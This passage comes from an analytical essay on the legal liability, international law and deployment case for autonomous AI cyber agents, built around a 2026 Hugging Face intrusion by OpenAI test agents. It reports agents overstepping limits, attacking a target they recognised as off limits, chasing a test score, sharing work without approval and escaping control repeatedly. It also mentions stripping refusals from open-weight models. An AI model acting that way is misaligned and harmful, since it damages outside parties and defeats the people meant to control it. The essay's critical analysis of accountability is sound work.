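Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion are at an early stage in California's courts. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, filed one on September 29, 2026. LASST accuses OpenAI's staff of causing the intrusion with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

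LASST was not the victim, so it has to show that it suffered a loss of its own. It argues that the intrusion forced it to divert staff and money. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case, which gives the argument some support. The group also relies on a state computer-crime law that covers someone who knowingly "causes" a computer "to be accessed". This wording fits a company that runs agents better than the CFAA's wording does, but LASST still has to prove that the company acted knowingly.

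California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

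The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right that the public shares. The nuisance claim doesn't require the state to prove that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face, but courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeals court used it against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids.

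Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the state is asking for an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The injunction may matter more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

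OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer faces. Being singled out may be unfair, but it is a weak legal defence, because American courts have held since the 1930s that a whole industry can be careless, and the next incident becomes more foreseeable as more developers have them.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that did what its users wanted. Perplexity's AI browser shopped on Amazon for customers who had given it their passwords, and Amazon says it kept doing so after Amazon withdrew permission. Alston & Bird report that a federal judge found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims and ordered a halt, but as of July the order was on hold pending an appeal. The judge applied ordinary rules on computer access. Those rules were easier to apply here than they would be for Hugging Face, because Amazon had told Perplexity to stop.

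### Proposals to change the law

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt draws on the law governing people who act for others, such as brokers and company directors. This law deals with problems that also arose in July. OpenAI gave its agents wide discretion and could not easily see what they were doing. The agents pursued a high test score instead of what OpenAI wanted, and they shared work in ways it had not approved. The usual legal remedies work less well on software because an agent has no licence or bonus to lose, and a person can't closely supervise thousands of agents working at machine speed. Kolt recognises these limits and proposes new ways to make agents visible to regulators and assign liability for what they do. His framework is more useful for explaining what went wrong than for helping a court decide how much Hugging Face should receive.

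Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both at Yale, describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and argue that companies should not escape liability by replacing a person with a program that can't have a guilty mind. Under their proposal, courts would judge the agent's conduct by an objective standard and hold the company responsible for it. A reasonable person with permission to attack one server would not have attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would be liable whatever its staff intended. This approach works well for compensation but is harder to defend in criminal law, where punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Courts would also have to decide what counts as reasonable for a system that hacks better than most experts but has worse judgment.

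*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. It also proposes giving agents legal duties but no rights. An agent that broke into a computer would then have committed a wrong, and a court could hold the company responsible as it would for a wrong committed by an employee. One objection is that laws are often unclear and differ between countries, so an agent might refuse lawful work or follow the wrong country's rules. A more basic difficulty is that some of the July agents understood that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. A legal duty would restrain such an agent only if developers could train it to obey rules it already understands.

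A few writers would go further and make AI systems legal persons, able to own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Companies are already legal persons, so the law doesn't require a legal person to be human. In principle, an agent with its own money or insurance could compensate its victims. But an agent with no money couldn't pay, and a developer could avoid liability by deliberately leaving its agent with few assets. In a 2024 case, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a refund. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

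## What does international law require of states that use autonomous cyber agents?

A state cannot disclaim responsibility for its agent under international law, just as Air Canada could not disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. Schmitt (2020) explains in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* that these systems are not independent actors in law, because people program them and decide to use them. It is harder to say whether a state has broken a rule when its agent does something nobody expected, and whether any person should be held responsible.

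States have agreed at the United Nations that international law applies to what they do in cyberspace, but they disagree about how it applies, and no treaty deals specifically with their cyber operations. The most influential guide is the non-binding *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of experts led by Schmitt set out 154 rules.

Much of the legal writing on agents comes from a project at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Estonia. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) collected the project's results, after years in which diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate meetings. The usual term is "autonomous cyber capability", meaning a cyber tool that operates without real-time human intervention. It covers AI agents, but also many firewalls and Stuxnet, the worm that damaged about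 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Several of the main papers date from 2020, so their examples are Stuxnet and invented cases, not agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

Another invented case raises most of the legal questions. The defence ministry of one country, the defender, runs an agent that guards the national power grid and is allowed to pursue intruders outside the country's own networks. Hackers working for a second country, the attacker, get into the grid through a server in a third country, the host. The agent traces them to that server and shuts it down within seconds. The server belongs to a hospital, which loses access to its patient records and has to turn ambulances away.

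### Whose act is it?

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it owes to another state. Anything a state's armed forces or intelligence agencies do in their official role is attributable to it. So is the conduct of a private group that acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

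The defence ministry is part of the state, so shutting down the hospital's server is the defender's act. Schmitt adds that whether the ministry could have foreseen the result doesn't matter at this stage. The defender also couldn't disown the act by showing that the agent had ignored its instructions. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, pointed out in March 2026 that a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. That rule concerns officials and institutions, and an agent is neither, but the ministry's decision to run it is still the state's conduct.

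Proving the facts may be much harder. The host might know only that somebody shut down the server, and an agent built on a model that anyone can download may leave few clues about who owns it.

### Sovereignty, intervention and force

Next, the host would ask which rule the defender had broken. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory, including the computers there. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) describes wide disagreement about how serious a remote operation's effects must be to violate that authority. Most states that have taken a position regard physical damage or injury as enough. Schmitt finds that the prevailing view also covers permanent loss of function, or damage that requires replacing parts.

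The UN Charter's ban on force has a higher threshold. Many states apply it by asking whether a cyber operation's "scale and effects" are comparable to those of an ordinary military attack. The table applies both rules to milder and more serious versions of the hospital case.

| What the agent does to the hospital | Breach of sovereignty? | Use of force? |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the network, looks around and leaves | Yes for France and Iran, no for states such as New Zealand | No |
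| Blocks the records for an hour, with no lasting effect | Disputed | Probably not |
| Destroys the server, so the hospital has to replace it | Yes for most states that recognise the rule | Possibly, depending on the scale |
| Causes a patient's death | Yes | Probably |

The United Kingdom, by contrast, recognises no separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, so in its view the defender would break the law only by using force or by intervening unlawfully in the host's affairs.

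A state can also violate sovereignty without causing damage, by taking over a task that belongs to another government. Schmitt's example is a police tool that enters computers abroad to gather evidence against criminals without the other state's consent. An agent that pursues an intruder may do much the same, so even a harmless pursuit can be unlawful.

The defender could not excuse itself by saying it meant no harm to the hospital, because neither the rule on sovereignty nor the ban on force depends on intent. Haataja illustrates this with an imaginary "AI Stuxnet" that is ordered to disrupt Iran's centrifuges and works out its own method. If it unexpectedly wrecked machinery in another country, the state that released it would still be responsible. An honest and reasonable mistake about the facts might be an excuse, but the law on this is unsettled. Schmitt argues against allowing it, since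 the victim would then have to bear the harm from another state's error. He also thinks the less control a state has over an operation, the more reasonable it is for that state to bear the risk.

Intent does matter for unlawful intervention, which means coercing another state over something it has the right to decide for itself, such as its elections or foreign policy. Schmitt describes a state that uses ransomware to close another country's only international port. This is intervention if the state wants to force that country to ship goods through the attacker's ports, but not if it wants money. The defender in the hospital case wasn't trying to coerce the host, so it did not intervene.

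The intent requirement is hard to apply to agents because they choose their own sub-goals. Suppose a government tells an agent to improve its position in trade talks, and the agent decides to blackmail the other side's minister. Haataja considers what the state intended in using the tool, not the particular effects it expected. Under that approach, an order to coerce would be enough for a breach, but a vague order to do well in the talks might not be. A government could therefore benefit from giving vague instructions.

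### Can a state lawfully strike back?

Schmitt considers three grounds that could justify an otherwise unlawful act as self-help. The defender would need one that justifies acting against the host, which did nothing wrong.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. The state must normally give notice first and demand that the other side stop, though it may skip the notice in urgent cases. It bears the risk of blaming the wrong country. A countermeasure could excuse damage to the attacker's networks, but not to the host's.

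The defence of necessity comes closer, because it can apply even if nobody knows who is behind an attack, and it can excuse harm to an innocent state. But the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Keeping the power on would probably qualify as an essential interest, but so would keeping a hospital open in the other state. The defence might succeed if the agent blocked one connection for a minute, but it would probably fail once ambulances had to turn back. It would also fail if the defender could have saved the grid by disconnecting part of it.

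Self-defence requires an armed attack, which most states regard as a more serious use of force. British officials have given the example of disabling air traffic control and bringing down an airliner. An intrusion that has not yet damaged the grid might fall short, although states may also act against an armed attack that is clearly imminent. States also disagree about whether the defender may use force inside a country that didn't launch the attack. The United States and others say it may if that country is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. An agent that strikes within seconds gives that country no chance to show that it is willing and able to do so.

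Judging how much force is proportionate is also difficult. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, argues that victim states should have some leeway, because a state that had to match an attack exactly would tend to respond too weakly. His main precedent is a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States threatened to block Air France's flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find the threat clearly disproportionate, and remarked that proportionality in such cases can only be approximate. Margulies would give this leeway only to states that take feasible precautions, and he regards unintended effects on a third country's networks as a potential use of force in their own right.

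Haataja concludes that automatic counterattacks are legally riskier than planned offensives. Planners usually know an offensive's target and likely effects in advance, so lawyers can review both. An agent that strikes back by itself would have to judge within seconds who the attacker is, how serious the attack is and what response would be lawful.

Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, worries that autonomous cyber operations could escalate conflicts. Attackers often route attacks through other people's machines, so a counterattack may hit a country that did not know it was involved, and that country may retaliate. Agents on each side could also react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs have done in stock market "flash crashes". A third state could deliberately set off such an exchange between two of its rivals. Deeks also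 cites scholars who think these fears are overblown because cyberattacks have rarely escalated. That record mostly reflects operations that people directed, so it is weaker evidence about agents.

### The law of armed conflict

If the two states were already at war, further rules would apply. They must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. They may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Fighting on a neutral country's territory is generally unlawful, though a state at war may sometimes act there if the neutral country fails to stop the enemy from using it.

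Hospitals have extra protection. They lose it only if someone uses them for acts harmful to the enemy, and then normally only after a warning with time to comply. The hackers' use of the server might make the server itself a military target, but the agent gave the hospital no warning before shutting the server down. The shutdown would therefore very likely be unlawful even if the agent had correctly identified the server.

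If the server belongs to a data centre that stores files for both the attacker's army and a hospital, the defender may be allowed to attack it, but proportionality requires weighing the harm to patients against the military gain. An agent that does the weighing needs information showing that the hospital depends on the server, which a network address doesn't provide. Margulies adds that small changes in an agent's inputs can change its decisions arbitrarily, that biased data may cause it to flag the wrong country as a suspect, and that people tend to trust its answers too readily.

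Margulies proposes four precautions. States should map an adversary's networks in advance, use more than one system so that one can monitor another, help repair unintended damage, and regularly review how their agents perform. In the hospital case, mapping the network might have revealed who owned the server, and help with repairs might have shortened the disruption. Margulies accepts that, outside armed conflict, these duties are partly a proposal about what the law should become.

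Mapping networks in advance raises a legal problem of its own, because it usually means entering them. Most states regard espionage as lawful in itself, but France and Iran regard any unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty. A state that followed Margulies' advice thoroughly might have to enter hospital networks in several countries to avoid harming the hospitals later.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

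The defending state would have to repair the harm to the host, usually by paying compensation. Outside an armed conflict, shutting down one hospital server is not an international crime, so international criminal law would probably not apply to anyone in the ministry, though domestic law might.

In war, a commander who deliberately sends an agent to attack a hospital commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. If the agent picks the hospital itself, the commander may have neither intended nor known about the attack. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge, and recklessness is not enough.

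Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose to fill this gap with a rule that holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their soldiers' crimes. A commander is liable only if he or she had effective control over the soldiers, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an agent resembles a soldier because both make their own decisions within a system of command.

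On this view, most of a commander's duty comes before deployment, because nobody can stop a strike that takes seconds. The commander should have the agent tested, limit where and how long it operates, and give it a list of protected targets. If the agent mistook a civilian network for a military one in training, the commander should have known it might attack a hospital. After an unlawful strike, the commander must have the fault fixed or withdraw the agent. If the agent is inside a closed enemy network where nobody can reach it, the commander may even have to warn the enemy.

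*A Weapon is No Subordinate* rejects the comparison between an autonomous agent and a soldier because command responsibility depends on a relationship between people and requires a subordinate who has committed every element of a crime and can be punished for it. Buchan and Tsagourias would reply that commanders are responsible for their own neglect of duty, not for the subordinate's crime. But the subordinate must still have committed a crime, and deliberately attacking a hospital requires an intent that a court is unlikely to find in software. As the law stands, the paper's objection seems stronger.

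The July 2026 intrusion exposes another weakness in the proposal. Buchan and Tsagourias wrote that an agent that departs from its orders isn't refusing to obey but has processed the information differently, and that a commander would not be responsible for a "rogue" weapon that pursued a goal outside its command. OpenAI's agents fit neither description well. They pursued the goal they had been given, but some noted that their target was off limits and attacked it anyway. Courts treat soldiers' disobedience as evidence that a commander lacked effective control. If they treated agents' disobedience the same way, a commander whose agent often ignored its limits could be harder to convict than one whose agent usually obeyed. Buchan and Tsagourias do say that a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a weapon that they couldn't control, but under their own test the rule doesn't apply to a commander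 who lacks effective control.

Governments also answer to their own legislatures. Deeks argues that agents could draw a country into hostilities before its legislature, or even its foreign ministry, had considered the matter. Influence would shift towards defence ministries, which set up the systems. She suggests that legislatures acquire more technical expertise and pass laws limiting how governments develop and use these tools, and that civilian lawyers and officials help write the rules in advance. Governments could already respond to sudden attacks without a vote, so agents worsen an existing problem. Writing the rules in advance would give a legislature a chance to debate the policy on counterattacks, which it doesn't have when an official decides in the middle of the night.

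### Is the existing law enough?

Schmitt thinks autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law". Haataja also finds no new legal issues, but he expects AI to make violations more likely because its behaviour is harder to predict.

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026), which is about autonomous weapons generally, argues that when nobody can see how a system reached a decision, it is hard to tell whether the system complied with the laws of war or who was responsible when it failed. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) adds that international criminal law has always assumed a human offender with intent, knowledge and control, and that it will have to change.

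The two sides are mostly discussing different rules. An agent's opacity is a much bigger problem for criminal law than for claims between states. A prosecutor trying to convict a commander needs to know what people intended and expected. But if a hospital in the host state loses its server, the defending state is responsible for that effect, whatever the agent's reason for choosing the server.

Marques argues that because autonomous agents are opaque, the law will rely even less on intent and more on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's act, and that the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible. In the hospital case, the server would have kept running if the agent had left it alone, and anyone who builds a tool to pursue hackers should expect them to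 hide behind other people's machines. Marques would also hold a state responsible if an enemy had tampered with the agent's training data, because this is a well-known technique. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain of causation.

A foreseeability test is more lenient to states than Schmitt's approach, under which a state can violate sovereignty through an effect that nobody could have foreseen. The test would leave some victims without compensation. The incidents of 2026 narrow the difference because every government now has reason to expect that agents will sometimes ignore their limits. A court would still have to decide how specific that expectation must be, because it is much harder to foresee that an agent will shut down a particular hospital than that it will overstep its limits.

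### When no state gave the order

If a private company's agent breaks into a foreign hospital without any government involvement, the attack is not an act of the company's home state. It could be one if the government later adopted the attack as its own, or if the company had been working for the government. For example, some American companies are now allowed to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal oversight, and the United States would probably be responsible for what their agents did.

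Otherwise the home state owes at most due diligence, which means it may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The *Tallinn Manual* applies this duty to cyberspace, so a government that learns of a serious attack from its territory must take feasible steps to stop it. Some governments dispute that the duty is binding in cyberspace, and a UN expert group described a similar commitment in 2015 as voluntary.

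Even if the duty is binding, it would have done little to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI itself recognised the attack only after it was over. If the victim had been a hospital abroad, the US government would probably have learned of the attack too late to stop it, and so would not have breached the duty. The manual's experts also rejected a general duty to prevent attacks before anyone knows of them, so a government would not be in breach just because it left AI developers unregulated.

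Environmental law is stricter. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, decided in its final form in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged land in Washington State. A victim state could argue by analogy that governments must control dangerous agents before they do harm. But the smelter caused physical damage, while the agents in July mostly copied data and took credentials.

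The victim state would have few forceful options. It could ask the home state for help, or try to sue or prosecute the company under its own laws. It could take countermeasures only if the home state had also broken international law, for example by knowing about the attack and doing nothing, as Schmitt notes. The hospital could not take countermeasures, because international law reserves them for states, and hacking back would be a crime in most countries.

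## What is the case for deploying autonomous agents?

The law can determine who pays after an agent breaks into a hospital, but it offers much less guidance on whether anyone should have been running the agent. Supporters of deployment argue that defenders need agents because attackers have them, that developers must measure dangerous abilities before release, that agents do useful work, and that careless developers will lead if careful ones hold back. Each argument justifies some uses of agents, but usually agents with less autonomy than those that caused trouble in 2026.

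### Defenders need agents too

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo and colleagues make the argument from defence roughly as follows:

1. Agents let attackers tailor attacks to thousands of victims, faster than human defenders can respond.
2. Developers can't prevent this by training their models to refuse, because attackers can take an open-weight model and remove the refusals.
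3. Defenders can predict such attacks at the same scale only if they have agents that can attack.
4. Defenders should therefore build attacking agents of their own.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. The researchers would keep the attacking agents inside audited copies of real systems, cut off from the internet. They would then use what those agents learned to help train other agents that can only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, and would deploy only these repairing agents in the real world.

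Some evidence supports the first premise. In the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). A company that installs updates once a month will often be too late. Defenders are also short of people. R Street Institute's *The Rise of AI Agents* cites a 2025 estimate that the world lacks more than 4 million security workers.

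But AI doesn't seem to be the main cause of this speed so far. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing an operational part, and people still chose the targets. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to rely on agents much more, and the automated attack on French websites in November suggests they may be right.

### Can defenders patch as fast as agents find flaws?

Agents are now very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

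Repairs are much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, because they often depend on volunteer maintainers. As of November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629. On May 22, it had reported 1,596 and maintainers had fixed 97 (Coopersmith, 2026). The share fixed doubled from 6% to 12% between those dates, but the number of unfixed reports tripled to nearly 4,500 because Anthropic was reporting about 150 flaws a week and maintainers were fixing about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

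These figures are imperfect. Anthropic probably misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce, and it sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. It also found in November that many of its reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the data and objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing a flaw before maintainers have fixed it would help attackers. But it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can use to check the details once they come out.

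The slow repairs are the most serious problem for the argument from defence. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Delay is risky because other people may find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, identified 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Even a finished repair can help attackers, who can study it to find the flaw and then attack machines whose owners haven't installed the update.

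Supporters of the approach can reply that the flaws already existed and that attackers have so far used few of them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) finds that the number of disclosed flaws rose by 105% in a year, while the number known to be exploited rose by 37%. This suggests that the average flaw became less likely to be exploited, but defenders still had more exploited flaws to deal with.

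Agents can also speed up repairs. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Google has connected its flaw-finding service to an agent that writes a repair, tests it and attaches it to the report. Google's engineers still reviewed each proposed repair during the trial period (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*).

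Dontje expects the flood of reports to slow eventually, because much of it comes from a limited supply of old code. If so, defenders would gain a lasting advantage, since attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has fixed. The next year or two could still be difficult. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos found.

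There is therefore good evidence for deploying agents that find and repair flaws with the owner's agreement. The evidence doesn't support sending agents after attackers on other people's networks, because that would leave the defender's own flaws open.

### The "limited window" letter

In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter making the argument from defence. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". It also refers to a "defenders' window", because the same advances in AI already help defenders fix old weaknesses.

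The letter asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as it would an attack in progress. Security companies should help hospitals and utilities install defensive tools and check that repairs work. Governments should pay for defence, starting with essential services that can't afford it, and AI developers should provide training, "significant funding" and access to their models. The letter sets no amounts or deadlines.

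Much of this is sensible whether or not attacks increase as forecast. A water company with unpatched software and weak passwords should fix both anyway. But the developers who signed are also building the models that are reducing the time left to prepare, and the letter doesn't ask them to slow down. It also doesn't mention the Hugging Face intrusion, although OpenAI had made its role public five weeks earlier. It makes a good case for giving defenders AI tools quickly, but it barely addresses how much those tools should do without a person's approval.

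### Developers must know what their agents can do

The argument from knowledge is that before release, developers should test agents on realistic tasks with their safeguards off, because some dangerous abilities appear only under those conditions and a developer can't choose the right safeguards for an ability it hasn't measured.

This argument is limited in scope but hard to dispute. AISI's tests on Zero Energy showed that the Astra models could take over a hardened network, which nobody could have established by asking them questions. Tests can also protect people directly. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a Firefox flaw that GPT-5.5 found during safety evaluations. Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six entrants who had signed up to attack Firefox withdrew.

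However, such tests also produced most of the serious intrusions in 2026. Could the knowledge justify tests that can reach outsiders?

One defence is that tests with live internet access might reveal abilities that closed tests miss. A model may behave differently if it recognises an imitation network, and an agent without the internet can't download the tools or look up the information that a real attacker would use. Just Security also describes the summer's incidents as "warning shots" that let people learn with little harm done.

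The first point has some merit, but extra realism justifies a risk to outsiders only if the result could change what the developer does. Zero Energy was a simulation, yet AISI considered its results strong enough to support OpenAI's highest danger rating. Once a closed test has shown that a model needs the strictest safeguards, an open test adds little to the decision to apply them. If testers need real targets, they can ask the owners for permission. Companies already pay human specialists to attack their systems, with an agreement about what is off limits.

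The point about warning shots is weaker. The incident that taught these lessons did little harm to the public, but it did harm Hugging Face. OpenAI also hadn't designed its exercises to find out whether agents would attack an outside party, so what it learned can't justify the decision to run them. Just Security and Zhuo et al. both recommend testing in secure, realistic ranges. The need to measure dangerous abilities is a strong reason to build better ranges, but it does little to justify exposing people who never agreed to take part.

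### Agents do useful work

The simplest argument is that agents save people time and prevent harm, and that people should use a tool if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The claim about benefits is at least partly true. In Patch the Planet, a project to improve open-source software, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits used agents to build a system that feeds programs unusual inputs to expose flaws. The job took less than a day, and the engineers estimated that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers had accepted 37 of the project's repairs by late June 2026. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped staff at one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

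These are real results, but the companies selling the models published most of them and presumably chose good examples. "Several weeks" is an estimate, since nobody built the same system by hand for comparison. Some of the time saved may just be work shifted to other people. Kilian and Ingram write that many open-source developers have received AI-written fixes that took more time to review than they were worth.

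A further objection is that most of this work was not very autonomous. Trail of Bits staff set the goals for the testing system and checked every security flaw by hand before reporting it, because the models produced so many false alarms. On the five-level scale of autonomy, people mostly acted as collaborators or approvers. The results show that supervised agents are useful, but provide little evidence of how much more people would gain by running them unsupervised.

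Supporters could reply that human review now limits how much work gets done, so agents that needed less of it could do far more good. That is plausible, especially for tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse, but it is a forecast, and reviewers currently catch many errors.

### A break-even calculation

Even a large benefit can be outweighed by a small chance of disaster. Let B be the expected losses that a deployment prevents, C the cost of a runaway incident, and p the probability of such an incident that the deployment adds. The expected gain is B − p × C, so deployment pays only if

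p < B/C

Suppose a company wants to let agents repair the networks of several hundred hospitals without human approval. Doing so would prevent $100 million of expected losses a year. The table shows how much added risk per year would cancel that benefit.

| Cost of a runaway incident (C) | Highest acceptable added probability (B/C) |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10%, or 1 in 10 |
| $10 billion, about the damage from NotPetya | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
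| $100 billion | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| $100 trillion, nearly a year of world output | 0.0001%, or 1 in a million |

People who agree about how often agents misbehave can reach opposite conclusions about deploying them because they disagree about how bad an incident could get. The company can tolerate quite unreliable agents if the worst incident would cost $1 billion, but if it would cost $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is ten times too high.

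Uncertainty about C also lowers the limit. Suppose an incident has a 99% chance of costing $1 billion and a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion. The average cost is then about $11 billion, most of it from the rare disaster, and the acceptable probability falls from 10% to about 0.9%.

The limit applies to the whole deployment, so if the company runs 10,000 agents and can accept a total risk of 1%, each agent can add a risk of only about one in a million. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests found intrusions in about one run in 23,500. Those intrusions caused far less than $10 billion of damage, and nobody knows what fraction of intrusions would cause that much. But a developer would need at least a rough estimate of that fraction before claiming that its agents met the limit.

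B should also include only what the deployment adds. If agents that wait for approval would prevent $80 million of the hospitals' losses, full autonomy would add only $20 million. With C at $10 billion, removing the approvals would be worthwhile only if the extra risk stayed below 0.2%.

The calculation can't settle everything, because it treats a dollar lost by a stranger the same as a dollar saved by the company's customers, and no sum of money adequately represents human extinction. It is most useful for checking whether a claimed benefit is anywhere near large enough to justify deployment.

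### If careful developers hold back, careless ones will lead

The argument from competition tries to show that p is small, because most of the danger would exist whatever a careful developer did:

1. Other companies and states will deploy powerful agents even if a careful developer doesn't.
2. Whoever leads will have the best defences and the most influence over how others use agents.
3. It is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one.
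4. The careful developer should therefore deploy.

The first premise has held up fairly well. In May 2026 Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and by November OpenAI had released a more capable one, GPT-6.2 Astra. Just Security writes that adversary states "will not wait".

But every developer can use this argument, including the careless ones. Most companies consider themselves careful, yet both OpenAI and Anthropic have had agents break into real organisations. Each company that speeds up gives its rivals another reason to do so, which makes the first premise truer. A developer might reply that it didn't start the race and can't end it by dropping out. This may be right, but it doesn't show that joining the race makes anyone safer.

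Suppose a careless developer's agents have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and a careful developer's agents would have an independent chance of 2%. If the careful developer deploys and its rival carries on as before, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 11.8%. If the careful developer takes enough of its rival's business to halve the rival's risk, the chance falls to 6.9%. Its deployment would reduce the total risk only if it cut the rival's risk from 10% to below about 8.2%. A developer that makes this argument should therefore be able to explain how its deployment would change what its rivals do.

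Ethics and criminal law distinguish between justifying an act and excusing it. A justified act is right in the circumstances, such as using reasonable force in self-defence, while an excused act is still wrong but deserves less blame, such as committing a crime under threat. Competition can justify deployment if rivals would otherwise go ahead anyway, if the careful developer's involvement reduces the total harm, and if the rivals cannot realistically agree to hold back together. If only the first condition holds, the developer has at most an excuse, because it still added to the danger even though it faced real pressure and holding back might have achieved little.

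By this standard, the leading developers' excuse is stronger than their justification. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly that the industry should slow down, so neither can easily claim that the other would never consider an agreement. They can fairly answer that they don't speak for developers in China or for any government. But developers also have options between full release and doing nothing. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, which helped to fix flaws without making the model public.

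A state has a stronger case for using agents to repair computer systems at its own hospitals and power companies than for using them to attack, because repairs reduce harm whatever its rivals do. Competition with rivals does less to justify attack agents. Having them doesn't make a rival's attack agents less dangerous unless the threat of retaliation deters their use, and such threats are hard to make credible in cyberspace.

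## What is the case against deploying autonomous agents?

A break-even calculation compares total benefits with total risks. Critics of deployment object that it leaves out who bears the risk, who is responsible for the harm, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether anyone knows how likely it is. A simpler objection is that agents become more dangerous as people give them more control.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

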